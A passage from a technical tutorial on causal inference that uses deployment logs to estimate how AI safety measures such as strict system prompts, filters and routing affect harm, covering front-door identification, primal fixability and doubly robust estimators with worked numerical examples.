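| Model's response | Harm rate, prompt on | Harm rate, prompt off | Average over T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complied | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Refused | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.125 |

The averages give each column a weight of one half because half the accounts have the prompt on. The model refuses 60% of requests with the prompt on and 20% with it off, so

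E[Y(1)] = 0.6 × 0.125 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.175

E[Y(0)] = 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.225.

The difference is −0.05, which is the true 5-point reduction. When the analyst adjusted for refusals as if they were a confounder, the same four harm rates gave an estimate of +14.4 points.

Without the weights of one half, the analyst would underestimate the effect of refusal. Comparing all refused requests with all the others would give harm rates of 0.1475 and 0.22, because accounts with the prompt on send 75% of refused requests but only a third of the rest. Refusal would appear to cut harm by 7.25 percentage points, when it actually cuts it by 12.5.

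The formula also needs data in all four cells. If the prompt made the model refuse every request, the logs would contain no compliant answers with the prompt on, so we could not calculate the 0.34 from them.

Logged context fits in easily. If X influences T, M and Y, the analyst applies the formula within each value of X and averages the results:

E[Y(t)] = Σₓ P(X = x) Σₘ P(M = m | T = t, X = x) Σₜ′ P(T = t′ | X = x) E[Y | T = t′, M = m, X = x].

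A common cause of refusal and harm is therefore harmless if the logs record it.

A hidden common cause of refusal (M) and harm (Y) adds the edge M ↔ Y to the front-door graph, which puts all three variables in one district. In step 2, M and Y now form a single district, so T is the only variable left to fix. T can't be fixed because it shares a district with its descendants M and Y, so the procedure fails.

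By completeness, some other world must fit the same graph and produce the same logs with a different effect. Here is one. Half the accounts are of kind 1, and their operators always use the strict prompt. The other half are of kind 0, and their operators never do. The model refuses the most bluntly worded requests: the bluntest 60% with the prompt on and the bluntest 20% with it off. Harm depends only on the kind of account and the wording:

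- kind 1, bluntest 60% of requests: 0.17
- kind 1, other requests: 0.34
- kind 0, bluntest 20% of requests: 0.08
- kind 0, other requests: 0.16

In this world neither the prompt nor a refusal changes anyone's behaviour, so the effect is zero. But the logs have the same share of accounts with the prompt on, the same refusal rates and the same four harm rates as in the invented population. An analyst who assumed the front-door graph would therefore wrongly calculate a 5-point reduction again.

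The last graph has both hidden confounding and a direct effect, so the prompt can influence harm without going through refusals, for example by making the model's compliant answers more cautious. The analyst can still reach {M} but not {Y}. After fixing M, the analyst cannot fix T, because T still has an arrow to Y and shares a district with it.

The invented population fits this graph, with a direct effect that happens to be zero. A population with no hidden confounding also fits it and produces identical logs. In that population, the prompt and refusals jointly produce the four harm rates in the table, and the raw difference of +9.4 points is the true effect. So with this graph, we cannot tell from the logs even whether the prompt reduces harm or increases it. If the logs lacked M, the graph would be just T → Y with T ↔ Y, and the procedure would fail for the same reason.

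### A quicker test: primal fixability

A treatment T is primal fixable if its district contains none of its children, the variables it affects directly. To test this by hand, the analyst follows two-headed arrows from T as far as they go and checks whether any variable reached also has an arrow from T.

T is primal fixable in the first two graphs but not in the other two. In the third graph, no hidden factor influences both T and M, but T still fails because the chain T ↔ Y ↔ M puts M in T's district. Primal fixability is less demanding than fixability because it excludes only T's children from T's district, while fixability excludes all of T's descendants. In the front-door graph, T is primal fixable but not fixable.

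When T is primal fixable, one formula covers every case. Order the logged variables so that causes come before effects, T comes after everything it does not affect, and Y comes last. (Variables affected by Y are unnecessary, so the analyst can drop them.) Then divide the variables into three groups:

- C contains everything before T.
- L contains T and the later variables in its district.
- R contains the remaining later variables.

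Each variable also has a Markov pillow, which is its Markov blanket in the graph restricted to that variable and those before it. The formula given by Bhattacharya and colleagues is then

E[Y(t)] = Σ y × P(c) × { Π over R of P(r | pillow of r), with T = t } × { Σₜ′ Π over L of P(l | pillow of l), with T = t′ }.

The first sum runs over the values of all variables except T. Factors for the variables in R use the value t the analyst is asking about. Factors for the variables in L use the values T actually took, and the formula sums over those values.

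In the front-door graph, L is {T, Y} and R is {M}, which gives the front-door formula. When T has no hidden confounding, L contains only T, whose probabilities sum to one and drop out, leaving back-door adjustment. The formula can also be rewritten as a weighted average of the logged outcomes, which is useful for estimation.

Some graphs pass the test even though neither the back-door nor the front-door formula applies. In one of Guo and Nabi's examples, T directly affects both M and Y and has a hidden common cause with a later variable, here called K. K might record whether a user rephrases a request after the first reply. Operators with persistent users may be more likely to choose a strict prompt, and persistent users rephrase more. Suppose that refusals affect rephrasing, rephrasing affects harm, and persistence affects harm only through rephrasing. Adjusting for K would be wrong because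 the prompt affects it through refusals, and leaving it out would leave the back-door path T ↔ K → Y open. But T's children are M and Y, and its district is {T, K}, so T is primal fixable and

E[Y(t)] = Σ P(x) P(m | t, x) { Σₜ′ P(t′ | x) P(k | t′, m, x) } E[Y | t, m, k, x],

where the first sum runs over x, m and k.

Tian and Pearl proved that primal fixability is necessary and sufficient for identifying the joint distribution of all the other logged variables when someone sets T. It is therefore sufficient for identifying the effect of T on Y, but not necessary, because a graph can fail the test due to a variable that has nothing to do with Y.

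Suppose no hidden factor confounds the prompt (T) and harm, but the logs also include a satisfaction rating. The prompt affects the rating, and a hidden factor influences both the prompt and the rating. T is then not primal fixable, because the rating is a child of T and in the same district. The joint effect of T on the rating and harm is not identified, but its effect on harm alone is. The rating does not influence harm, so the analyst can sum over it, which makes T fixable. Guo and Nabi give several graphs in which removing one or more variables this way makes T primal fixable, and one in which no such removal helps.

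The full procedure can also succeed in graphs where a hidden connection between T and Y seems to rule out an answer. A simplified version of an example from Bhattacharya and colleagues has the arrows X → Z → T → Y, with T ↔ X and X ↔ Y. Suppose X is an account's record of past violations, and Z is whether the provider's dashboard recommends the strict prompt, which depends only on that record. How closely an operator watches its users may influence both the recorded violations and the use of the prompt (T). How risky those users are influences both the violations and later harm (Y).

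Here T is in the same district as its child Y, through X, so T is not primal fixable. No adjustment set works either. X is a collider on the path T ↔ X ↔ Y, so adjusting for X opens that path. If we don't adjust for X, the path T ← Z ← X ↔ Y is open unless we adjust for Z. But Z is an effect of X, so adjusting for Z partly opens the path T ↔ X ↔ Y.

Step 1 lists only Y, because X and Z influence harm solely through the prompt. The analyst therefore needs to fix Z, X and T. Z is alone in its district, so it can go first, and dividing by P(Z | X) leaves P(X) P(T, Y | X, Z). X then has no outgoing arrows, so the analyst sums over it. That removes the only connection between T and Y through two-headed arrows, and T becomes fixable. The result is

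E[Y(t)] = Σₓ P(x) P(t | x, z) E[Y | t, x, z] ÷ Σₓ P(x) P(t | x, z).

The analyst can use either value of z, with or without the recommendation. If the graph is right, both give the same answer, so a clear disagreement between them would be evidence against the graph.

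## Which deployment logs fit a usable graph

The identification procedure assumes the graph is correct, so its usefulness for real logs depends on whether an accurate graph of the product has enough missing arrows. The table shows whether five common kinds of mitigation meet this condition. The verdicts are new derivations, not published findings, and each holds only for the graph described in the matching passage below.

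| Mitigation | Verdict | Deciding reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter that reads only logged text | Not computable, but limited in size | Blocked messages never occur with the filter off |
| Stricter system prompt, one reply | Identified if the front-door graph holds | The model's reply depends only on its input and chance |
| Limit or reminder chosen by the user | Not identified | The user's motivation affects the choice, later use and harm |
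| Routing by a logged score | Identified only near the threshold | The score alone decides who is routed |
| System prompt over several turns | Identified while users cannot see the setting | The setting directly affects only the model's replies |

### A filter that reads only logged text

Suppose a filter applies a fixed rule to each message and blocks the ones it flags. T is whether the filter is on, X is the text, and M is whether the filter blocked the message. T and X together determine M, so no hidden factor can influence it. If the log contains X, the graph can't have a T ↔ M or M ↔ Y edge.

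The graph is therefore valid, but the data needed to use it do not exist. For a flagged text, the front-door formula requires the harm rate after messages are blocked with the filter off and after messages are delivered with the filter on. Neither case ever happens, so a larger log would not help.

The logs still limit how large the effect can be. If the filter affects harm only by blocking messages, it has no effect on messages it doesn't flag. When the harm outcome Y is 0 or 1, the filter's effect on a flagged message is between −1 and 1, so its average effect across all messages cannot exceed the flagged share in either direction. For example, a filter that flags 2% of messages can change the harm rate by at most 2 percentage points.

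For deployments that leave the filter off, an analyst can get a tighter limit on its effect by running its rule over their stored messages. If harm followed 5% of the messages the rule would have flagged, the filter could have prevented harm after at most 0.1% of all messages in those deployments. These limits apply to messages as written, so they don't cover any effect the filter has on harm by leading users to learn what it catches and reword their requests.

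Malfunctions can restore some of the missing data. *The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024) examines a similar pattern among Uber and Lyft passengers. Passengers can authorise a shared ride for a lower fare, but they share only if the app finds someone going the same way. Those who don't authorise sharing never share, so one of the four combinations of T and M has no data. The front-door formula then gives the effect only for those who chose the treatment. Passengers who authorised sharing tipped less, and Bellemare and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between them and the passengers who didn't.

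A filter that sometimes times out under heavy load would create the same pattern, because some flagged messages would get through for reasons unrelated to the user. In deployments that use the filter, its effect on flagged messages would be the share blocked multiplied by the difference in harm between blocked messages and those that got through. The analyst would have to log the load, or at least the time, because risky users may be more active at busy hours.

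### A stricter system prompt

A language model's reply depends on its input and on the random choices made while generating text. Jin and Syrgkanis consider it natural to assume that, for systems that keep no state between calls, who is asking makes no further difference. For this to hold, X must contain every input that affects the model's behaviour. Then the type of customer, U, can influence both the operator's choice of prompt and later harm, but it has no arrow into the reply, M. If the prompt also affects harm only through the reply, the result is the front-door graph.

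Operators who adopt a strict prompt often change other things too. For example, an operator might suspend suspicious accounts faster. The front-door graph allows for this, because the operator's caution is then one more hidden common cause of T and Y. It does not allow for unlogged changes to what the model receives, such as switching off web search. That may change refusals, and the analyst will then attribute the difference to the prompt.

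X also has to include the request, because its wording can affect both refusal and harm. If a log keeps only a topic label, part of the wording's influence stays hidden, which adds the edge M ↔ Y to the graph.

A long follow-up can also give T a route to Y that bypasses M. The earlier specification for a strict safety prompt counts harm over 30 days but defines M as refusal of the first request. If the prompt stays in force, it also changes later replies, which can affect Y. The analyst could count only harm traceable to the first reply, or include all the replies and use the multi-turn graph described below. This problem doesn't arise in the invented population because each account sends a single request.

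### Limits and reminders that users choose

Now let T be a daily time limit or break reminder that users can switch on, M the time they spend afterwards, and Y a later harm such as lost sleep. Someone who has resolved to cut down is more likely to switch on the limit, would probably have spent less time anyway, and may sleep better for other reasons. This hidden resolve adds the edges T ↔ M, M ↔ Y and T ↔ Y. T is then in the same district as its child M, so it is not primal fixable.

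Guo and Nabi show that an effect can sometimes be identified even when the graph fails that test, but here the full procedure fails too. This graph adds T ↔ M to the earlier unidentified graph, in which M and Y share a hidden cause, and adding a connection cannot restore identification.

The analyst could define M as something the software does, such as displaying the reminder after an hour of use. A logged rule would then set M, but this has the same problem as the filter, because no reminder ever appears when the setting is off. The user also knows about the setting and may stop after 50 minutes to avoid the reminder, which is an effect of T that records of displayed reminders don't capture.

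Having a parent choose the limit doesn't help much either, because the teenager's own motivation still affects both time spent and harm, and the family's circumstances still affect both the choice of limit and the harm. If the provider instead imposes limits according to a logged rule, the next case applies.

### Routing by a logged score

Suppose a router sends a message to a more cautious model whenever a distress score S is at least 0.7. The routing decision T depends only on S, so S blocks every back-door path, even if the score uses signals missing from the log, because those signals can affect routing only through the score. The log must contain the score the router used, not one recomputed later by a newer classifier.

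Back-door adjustment for S requires routed and unrouted messages with the same score. There are no such pairs, because every message scoring above the 0.7 threshold went to the cautious model and none below it did. The provider can still compare messages just above the threshold with messages just below it, which is called a regression discontinuity design. This requires harm to vary smoothly with the score apart from the effect of routing, and it gives the effect only for borderline messages. If routing cuts harm by 1 point at a score of 0.7 and by 10 points at 0.95, the comparison estimates the 1-point effect, though the provider probably cares more about the 10-point effect.

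Changing the threshold widens the range of scores over which routed and unrouted messages can be compared. If the provider lowers it from 0.7 to 0.6 at the start of July, messages scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 are not routed in June but are routed in July. The month then becomes a possible confounder, since other parts of the product may also have changed. If a log stores only a severity level, such as low, medium or high, analysts can't identify borderline messages to compare.

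If users can override the router, T should be the router's decision, not the model that answered, because users' hidden motives for overriding would otherwise affect T.

### Conversations of several turns

In a longer conversation, the model's first reply affects what the user writes next, which affects the second reply. Let M₁ and M₂ be the two replies and K the user's message between them. A strict system prompt stays in force throughout, so the graph has these arrows:

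- T → M₁ and T → M₂, because the prompt is part of the input for both replies.
- M₁ → K, M₁ → M₂ and K → M₂, because each message responds to what came before.
- M₁ → Y, K → Y and M₂ → Y.
- T ↔ K, T ↔ Y and K ↔ Y, because U influences the operator's choice, the user's persistence and harm.

The front-door criterion fails here. With the two replies as mediators, the path T ↔ K → M₂ confounds the effect of the prompt on the second reply, and M₂ ← K ↔ Y confounds the effect of that reply on harm. Adding K to the mediators doesn't help because K shares a hidden cause with T.

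T is nevertheless primal fixable. Its district is {T, K, Y}, its children are M₁ and M₂, and the two sets have no member in common. Bhattacharya and colleagues work through a similar graph, in which a later variable and the outcome both share the treatment's district. Applying their general formula gives

E[Y(t)] = Σ P(m₁ | t) P(m₂ | t, m₁, k) { Σₜ′ P(t′) P(k | t′, m₁) E[Y | t′, m₁, k, m₂] },

where the first sum runs over m₁, k and m₂. Here t enters the factors for the model's replies, and t′ enters those for the user's behaviour. Further turns add further factors of both kinds, and logged context enters as a condition in each.

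A change to the invented population shows the advantage of the longer formula. Suppose all risky users, and only they, rephrase a refused request once. The model refuses the rephrased request 30% of the time with the prompt on and 10% with it off. Harm depends on the last answer in the same way as before. The true harm rate is 0.217 if every account has the prompt and 0.243 if none does. The longer formula gives exactly this reduction of 2.6 points, while the plain front-door formula gives 1.8 points with the last answer as the mediator and 2.0 with the first.

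If the setting applied only to the first reply, the plain formula would be enough, because everything that happened later, hidden or not, would be part of how M₁ affects harm.

The effect is no longer identifiable once users can see the setting. Someone who knows that strict mode is on may, for example, split a request into harmless-looking parts. This adds T → K, and because K is in T's district, T is no longer primal fixable. The full procedure also fails, because K and Y form a district that the analyst can reach only by fixing T, and the new arrow prevents that. Providers have good reasons to tell users about safeguards, as Anthropic did when it made its hidden model switch visible, but doing so makes the effect harder to estimate from logs.

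### Auditing the missing arrows

An analyst who uses the front-door graph assumes that three connections are absent. Engineering choices support some of these assumptions much better than others.

| Absent connection | What a product team can do | What breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T → Y | Let the setting reach people only through logged replies | Visible settings, slower replies, staff who watch strict accounts more closely |
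| T ↔ M | Log the complete input and store every model version | Unlogged tools or sampling settings that operators change along with the prompt |
| M ↔ Y | Log the request and everything the model receives about the user | Memory, personalisation, tool results that depend on the user |

The absence of T → Y deserves the most attention. Wu and Robeva (2026) prove in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* that whenever T has a route to Y that bypasses M, some distribution consistent with the graph makes the formula wrong. In some graphs, the formula still holds when one or both of the conditions on confounding fail. For example, an analyst might store each reply with an extra field that shares a hidden cause with harm but has no connection to the prompt or the refusal. Including that field among the mediators violates the usual criterion but doesn't change the answer. In a graph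 with only T, M and Y, however, M ↔ Y still invalidates the formula.

Good logging can largely rule out T ↔ M and M ↔ Y when software produces the mediator. *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects* (Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about recommender systems, where hidden confounding of the mediator is not a concern because researchers usually know or control how the system assigns recommendations. A language model's reply is comparable if someone can reconstruct the exact call that produced it, including the system prompt, conversation history, retrieved documents, tool results, sampling settings and model version.

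Memory is a common source of confounding. OpenAI's safety summaries carry earlier signs of danger into later conversations, so a refusal can become more likely because of a user's history, which also predicts harm. Conditioning on X blocks this path if the log stores the summary text as part of X. If the summary has expired by the time of the analysis, the graph needs M ↔ Y and the effect is no longer identified. Custom instructions, account trust scores and search results that vary with a user's location raise the same problem.

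The model's infrastructure cannot guarantee that T → Y is absent, because that depends on what people do. A product team can hide the setting, but it cannot stop an operator from mentioning strict mode in its terms of service. Outcome measurement can also add the arrow. If reviewers check accounts under the strict prompt more closely, they will find more harm there, regardless of what was in the replies.

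### Full text or a coarse label

M could be the full text of the reply or a coarse label such as "refused" or "complied". Either choice makes one of two requirements easier to meet and the other harder.

Full mediation is plausible when the mediator is the complete text of the reply, because a user who cannot see the prompt can react only to the reply. But the front-door formula compares accounts that received the same reply under different prompts, and almost no two long replies are identical.

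Overlap may still hold in principle, because a language model gives some probability to nearly any text unless its sampling settings exclude unlikely words. But a reply's probabilities under the two prompts can differ greatly. If the strict prompt makes each word of a 200-word reply 5% more likely on average, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times as likely (1.05^200). A few records would then carry almost all the weight in the estimate.

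Using text to adjust for confounding can cause a related problem, the loss of overlap. The review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) cites a proof that strict overlap vanishes as the number of covariates grows, and lists the consequences for text as an open problem. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) illustrates the loss with a simulation in which treatment depends on a single hidden factor and overlap holds by construction. Replacing that factor with many noisy stand-ins, as text does, moved the estimated treatment probabilities towards 0 and 1. The share of records beyond the cut-offs of 0.03 and 0.97 rose with the number of stand-ins.

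Zhang and Cai distinguish this from a true failure of overlap, because an effect obscured only by irrelevant detail is still identified, though hard to estimate. They select the words that matter for confounding and discard the rest. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) presents a similar method, which learns a representation of the text that keeps enough information to account for confounding while dropping enough to avoid the overlap problem.

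A coarse label that records only whether the model refused has good overlap, because refusals and compliant answers both occur often under either prompt. But a strict prompt may also make compliant answers shorter, vaguer or more heavily hedged, and those changes affect harm without changing the label.

The ideas for confounding text suggest a compromise for mediators, which is to keep the features of a reply that could affect harm and drop those that merely reveal the prompt. Suppose the model can refuse, give a cautious answer or give a full one, with these probabilities and harm rates:

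| Reply | Prompt on | Prompt off | Harm, risky accounts | Harm, other accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Cautious answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Full answer | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With operators choosing the prompt as before, the true reduction in harm is 5.6 points. The front-door formula gives this result with all three categories, but merging the two kinds of compliant answer lowers the estimate to 3.5 points. The three categories work because each occurs under both prompts. If the strict prompt never allowed a full answer, overlap would fail again.

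Replaying logged requests through the stored model relaxes part of the overlap requirement. The formula needs the distribution of replies to the same request under each prompt. The text of a request may almost reveal the operator, and therefore the prompt, so many requests appear in the logs under only one prompt. An analyst with the stored model can run those requests under the other prompt. The logs are then needed only to estimate the harm that follows each kind of reply, which is possible if each kind occurs under the prompt actually used. In the routing case, the same approach could cover messages far from the threshold, provided the choice of model affects harm only through the kind of reply.

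Replay cannot help when the mediator M reveals the treatment by design. Suppose every reply under strict mode carries a notice saying that the mode is on. Full mediation may still hold, because the notice is part of the logged text. But overlap fails, because no reply can occur both with strict mode on and with it off. Leaving the notice out of M would restore overlap, but the notice's influence on users would then be a direct effect of strict mode, which violates full mediation.

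### How wrong the answer can be

The invented population shows how wrong the front-door formula can be when one of its assumptions fails. In each row below, the analyst applies the formula correctly to unlimited data. The numbers are changes in the harm rate, in percentage points.

| What changes | True effect | Front-door formula | Raw comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −5.0 | −5.0 | +9.4 |
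| Refusal rates depend on U | −5.75 | −3.6 | +6.4 |
| The prompt also deters harm directly by 2 points | −7.0 | −5.0 | +7.4 |
| The refusal label contains errors | −5.0 | −2.7 | +9.4 |
| Refusal rates depend on U, and operators choose at random | −5.75 | −1.9 | −5.75 |

In the second row, the model refuses risky accounts 80% of the time with the prompt on and 30% with it off. For other accounts, the rates are 40% and 10%. Accounts with the prompt on are mostly risky, so the prompt appears to raise refusals by 58 percentage points, but it actually raises them by 40. Refused requests also come disproportionately from risky accounts, so a refusal appears to cut harm by only 6.1 points, but its average effect is 12.5. These two errors partly cancel when the apparent effects are multiplied, and 0.58 times 6.1 gives 3.6 points.

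The third row assumes that the prompt lowers every account's chance of harm by a further 2 points, whatever the reply. The formula misses this reduction because it measures only how harm changes with the refusal rate. If a visible strict mode instead provoked users and directly raised harm by 7 points, the formula would still show a reduction of 5 points, although the true effect would be an increase of 2.

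Fulcher and colleagues show that in this situation the formula measures the part of the effect that runs through the mediator, with the prompt's direct influence left as it was in the logs, and that this quantity can be useful in its own right. This interpretation requires another assumption, about how an account's refusals under one setting relate to its harm under the other. *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025) repeats the point that no data can test this assumption, and that Pearl's original result does not need it.

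In the fourth row, the graph is right, but the software that labels replies detects only 80% of refusals and wrongly labels 5% of compliant answers as refusals. The estimate misses almost half the effect, even though the software is equally accurate in both arms. Recording the true replies would fix this error, which persists however much data is collected with the faulty labels.

The last row shows why the front-door formula should not be the default. When operators choose the prompt at random, the raw comparison is exactly right and the formula recovers only a third of the effect. *Bias and Sensitivity Analyses for Linear Front-Door Models* (Thoemmes and Kim, 2023) compares the two methods more broadly, letting all the assumptions fail at once, varying nine path strengths between −0.9 and 0.9, and discarding impossible combinations. The front-door formula's bias was no larger than the raw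 comparison's in only 27% of cases. That percentage applies to a grid in which violations are as strong as the confounding the formula is meant to remove, and does not estimate how often the formula fails in practice.

They also derive how the bias grows when the prompt strongly predicts the mediator. In a linear model with standardised variables, if the only violation is a hidden common cause of M and Y, the bias is

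α × δ ÷ (1 − α²),

where α is the correlation between T and M, and δ is the correlation that the hidden cause adds between M and Y. The correlation between prompt and refusal in the original invented population is about 0.41, which would make the bias about half of δ. At a correlation of 0.95, it would be almost ten times δ, though less of M's variation would then be left for a hidden cause to influence. A detailed mediator that almost gives away the prompt therefore magnifies small mistakes in the graph.

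Other work is more favourable to the formula. Glynn and Kashin (2018), in *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding*, applied it to a job training programme and argue that it can be a useful alternative to ordinary adjustment even when its assumptions fail. According to Bellemare and colleagues, its results there came close to experimental estimates. A strict system prompt seems closer to the favourable case, because operators are unlikely to choose safety prompts at random and hidden causes of refusal may be weak when the log holds the full input. In the second row of the table, the formula is off by about 2 points and the raw comparison is off by 12.

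## Building the doubly robust estimator

The front-door formula is exact when the analyst knows the true distribution of the logged variables. With a real log, the analyst must fit statistical models of how often the AI model refuses, how often harm follows, and how likely each account was to have the prompt, any of which may be wrong. A doubly robust estimator combines these statistical models so that some errors in them do not bias the result in large samples.

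### Augmented inverse-probability weighting

Suppose first that X blocks all confounding, so that back-door adjustment is valid. There are two simple ways to estimate E[Y(t)].

Regression uses an outcome model, μ(t, X), which predicts Y from the setting and the context. The analyst averages its predictions for setting t over all records. Inverse-probability weighting uses a treatment model, π(t | X), which gives the probability of setting t in each context. The analyst keeps only the records with T = t and divides each outcome by that probability. If 20% of accounts of a certain kind have the prompt on, each of those counts five times, to represent itself and four accounts with the prompt off.

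The augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator uses both models. It is the average over all records of

μ(t, X) + 1{T = t} ÷ π(t | X) × [Y − μ(t, X)],

where 1{T = t} equals 1 for records with setting t and 0 for the rest. The formula starts from the regression prediction and adds a correction. The correction takes the prediction errors in records that had setting t and weights them up to the whole population, which estimates how far the regression misses on average.

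The error of this estimator is a product. In a given context, a share π of records has setting t, and their prediction errors average μ − μ̂, where a hat marks a fitted model. After division by π̂, the correction averages (π ÷ π̂) × (μ − μ̂). The correction needed was μ − μ̂. The bias is therefore the average over contexts of

(π ÷ π̂ − 1) × (μ − μ̂),

which is zero if either model is right.

This example uses the invented population and assumes, for now, that the logs record U. The treatment model underestimates every probability of having the prompt by 10%, and the outcome model underestimates every harm rate by 2 percentage points. The true mean harm rate with the prompt on is 17.5%. Weighting alone gives 19.4%, regression alone gives 15.5%, and the combination gives 17.7%. The combination's error is the relative error in the weights (0.11) multiplied by the outcome model's error (2 points),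 or about 0.2 points.

The product of the two models' errors also matters when both models are flexible and roughly right. Machine-learning models usually improve more slowly than an ordinary average as data accumulate. If each model's error shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records, each error is about 0.03 at a million records. Their product is about 0.001, which is the size of ordinary sampling noise. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore require the models to converge faster than n^(−1/4).

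### Influence functions

An influence function φ gives each record's first-order contribution to an estimator's error. In a large sample,

estimate − truth ≈ (1/n) × Σ φ(record i),

where φ averages zero over the population. For a plain sample mean, φ is the record's Y minus the true mean. For the augmented estimator, it is the expression averaged above minus E[Y(t)].

An estimator's standard error is the standard deviation of its influence function, φ, divided by √n. The influence function also shows how to build an estimator when the target is more complicated than a mean. The analyst derives φ by working out how the identifying formula responds to a small change in the data distribution, then inserts the fitted models and picks the estimate that makes φ average zero over the log. This removes the first-order effect of errors in the models and leaves products of those errors.

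Bhattacharya and colleagues derived φ for every graph in which T is primal fixable, so an analyst can write down the estimator mechanically for any such graph. They built φ from two ways of weighting the log.

### Primal and dual weights

Both use the groups from the primal-fixable formula, where L contains T and the later members of its district, and R contains the other variables after T. In the front-door graph, L is {T, Y} and R is {M}.

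Primal weighting keeps only the records with T = t and multiplies each outcome by

{ Σₜ′ Π over L of P(l | pillow of l), with T = t′ } ÷ { Π over L of P(l | pillow of l) }.

As in ordinary weighting, this is one divided by a probability. Here it is the probability, in the kernel for T's district, of the setting T actually took given the other variables. Bhattacharya and colleagues call this probability a nested propensity score.

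In the invented population, a harmful account with the prompt on gets a weight of 0.125 ÷ (0.5 × 0.17) = 1.47 if the model refused and 0.25 ÷ (0.5 × 0.34) = 1.47 if it complied. Harmless accounts add nothing to the weighted sum because their Y is 0. The weighted sum for the 1,190 harmful accounts with the prompt on is 1,190 × 1.47, or 1,750, which is 17.5% of the 10,000 accounts and equals the true mean. Ordinary weights of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 would give 23.8%, the confounded rate.

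Dual weighting keeps every record, whatever its setting, and multiplies each outcome by

{ Π over R of P(r | pillow of r), with T = t } ÷ { Π over R of P(r | pillow of r) }.

The denominator uses the setting that T actually took. For the front-door graph, the ratio is the probability of the account's reply under setting t divided by its probability under the account's own setting. The table shows the calculation for the mean with the prompt on.

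| Accounts | Number | Harmful | Weight | Weighted harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt on, refused | 3,000 | 510 | 1 | 510 |
| Prompt on, complied | 2,000 | 680 | 1 | 680 |
| Prompt off, refused | 1,000 | 80 | 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3 | 240 |
| Prompt off, complied | 4,000 | 640 | 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 | 320 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,910 | | 1,750 |

The total is again 1,750. Dual weighting keeps the mix of operators and users unchanged and makes refusals as common everywhere as they are under the prompt.

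Primal weights need the treatment and outcome models, while dual weights need only the mediator model. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that these two sets of models are variationally independent, meaning that choosing one set doesn't restrict the other. Some estimators lack this property. One that Fulcher and colleagues discuss, for a related effect, needs a model of the outcome given treatment and mediator, and another of the outcome given treatment alone. If the mediator is binary and the first model is logistic, the second must have a complicated form, so two simple models can hardly both be right. An analyst using such an estimator therefore has fewer real chances of getting a correct estimate than the theorem suggests.

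### The front-door estimator in full

Let q(m | t, X) be the mediator model, which gives the probability of reply m under setting t. Let μ(t, m, X) now be the mean outcome after reply m under setting t, and define

h(m, X) = Σₜ′ π(t′ | X) μ(t′, m, X),

the harm to expect after reply m, averaged over the settings accounts actually had. The estimator of E[Y(t)] is the average over all records of the sum of three terms:

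- plug-in term: Σₘ q(m | t, X) μ(T, m, X)
- outcome correction: q(M | t, X) ÷ q(M | T, X) × { Y − μ(T, M, X) }
- mediator correction: 1{T = t} ÷ π(t | X) × { h(M, X) − Σₘ q(m | t, X) h(m, X) }

The plug-in term is the front-door formula with fitted models in place of the true probabilities. It uses each account's own setting T in the outcome model and t only in the reply model.

The outcome correction compares the harm that occurred with the harm the outcome model predicted. It weights the prediction errors by the dual weights, so that each error counts in proportion to how often that reply would occur under setting t.

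The mediator correction uses only accounts that had setting t. It compares the expected harm after the replies those accounts received with the expected harm after the replies the mediator model predicts. If the model predicts too few refusals, this term compensates for the error.

Fulcher and colleagues derived this influence function and describe the resulting estimator as the first doubly robust estimator of the front-door formula. It is consistent if the mediator model is correct, or if the outcome and treatment models are both correct, because each term in its bias is an error in the mediator model multiplied by an error in the outcome or treatment model.

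Here are the three terms for the mean with the prompt on in the invented population, with unlimited data and a correct treatment model.

| Models used | Plug-in term | Outcome correction | Mediator correction | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Harm rate of 0.2 everywhere | 0.200 | −0.025 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Refusal probability of 0.4 everywhere | 0.200 | 0 | −0.025 | 0.175 |
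| Both of these errors | 0.200 | −0.009 | 0 | 0.191 |

In the second row, the outcome model leaves out both the prompt and the reply. The mediator model is right, so the dual weights are right too, and the difference between the weighted harm rate of 0.175 and the predicted 0.2 exactly corrects the outcome model's error.

In the third row, the mediator model omits the prompt's effect on refusals, so the plug-in formula gives 0.20 for both settings, an estimated effect of zero. The actual refusal rate for accounts with the prompt on was 60%, which lowers the expected harm to 0.175. The mediator correction restores this figure.

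With both errors, no part of the calculation contains information about how the prompt changes harm. All the dual weights equal 1, the mediator correction vanishes because h is constant, and the estimate with the prompt on is the overall harm rate of 0.191. The estimate with the prompt off is also 0.191, so the estimated effect is zero. In the first three rows, the estimate with the prompt off is the correct 0.225.

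When the mediator model is wrong, the treatment model also matters. Suppose the refusal probability is 0.4 everywhere and the outcome model is correct, but the analyst believes that 70% of accounts have the prompt on when only half do. The estimates are 0.180 and 0.248, a reduction of 6.8 percentage points instead of 5.

The influence function also gives the standard error of the estimate. With all models correct, the standard deviation of φ for the difference between the two means is about 0.35. Dividing by the square root of the 10,000 accounts gives a standard error of about 0.0035, or 0.35 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −5.7 to −4.3 points. This interval is less than half as wide as the one for the raw comparison, because the front-door estimate does not directly compare total harm between the two groups. The calculation treats accounts as independent, which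 they aren't when one operator chooses the prompt for thousands of them.

### The general theorem

For other primal-fixable graphs, the estimator has a plug-in term and one correction for each logged variable after T. Each correction is a weight multiplied by the change in the prediction of Y when that variable becomes known. For a variable in R, the weight is zero unless T = t, in which case it is 1 divided by the product of the probabilities of the earlier L variables. For a variable in L, the weight is the dual ratio for the earlier R variables.

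The conversation of two replies from the previous section shows the pattern.

| Variable | Group | Weight on its correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
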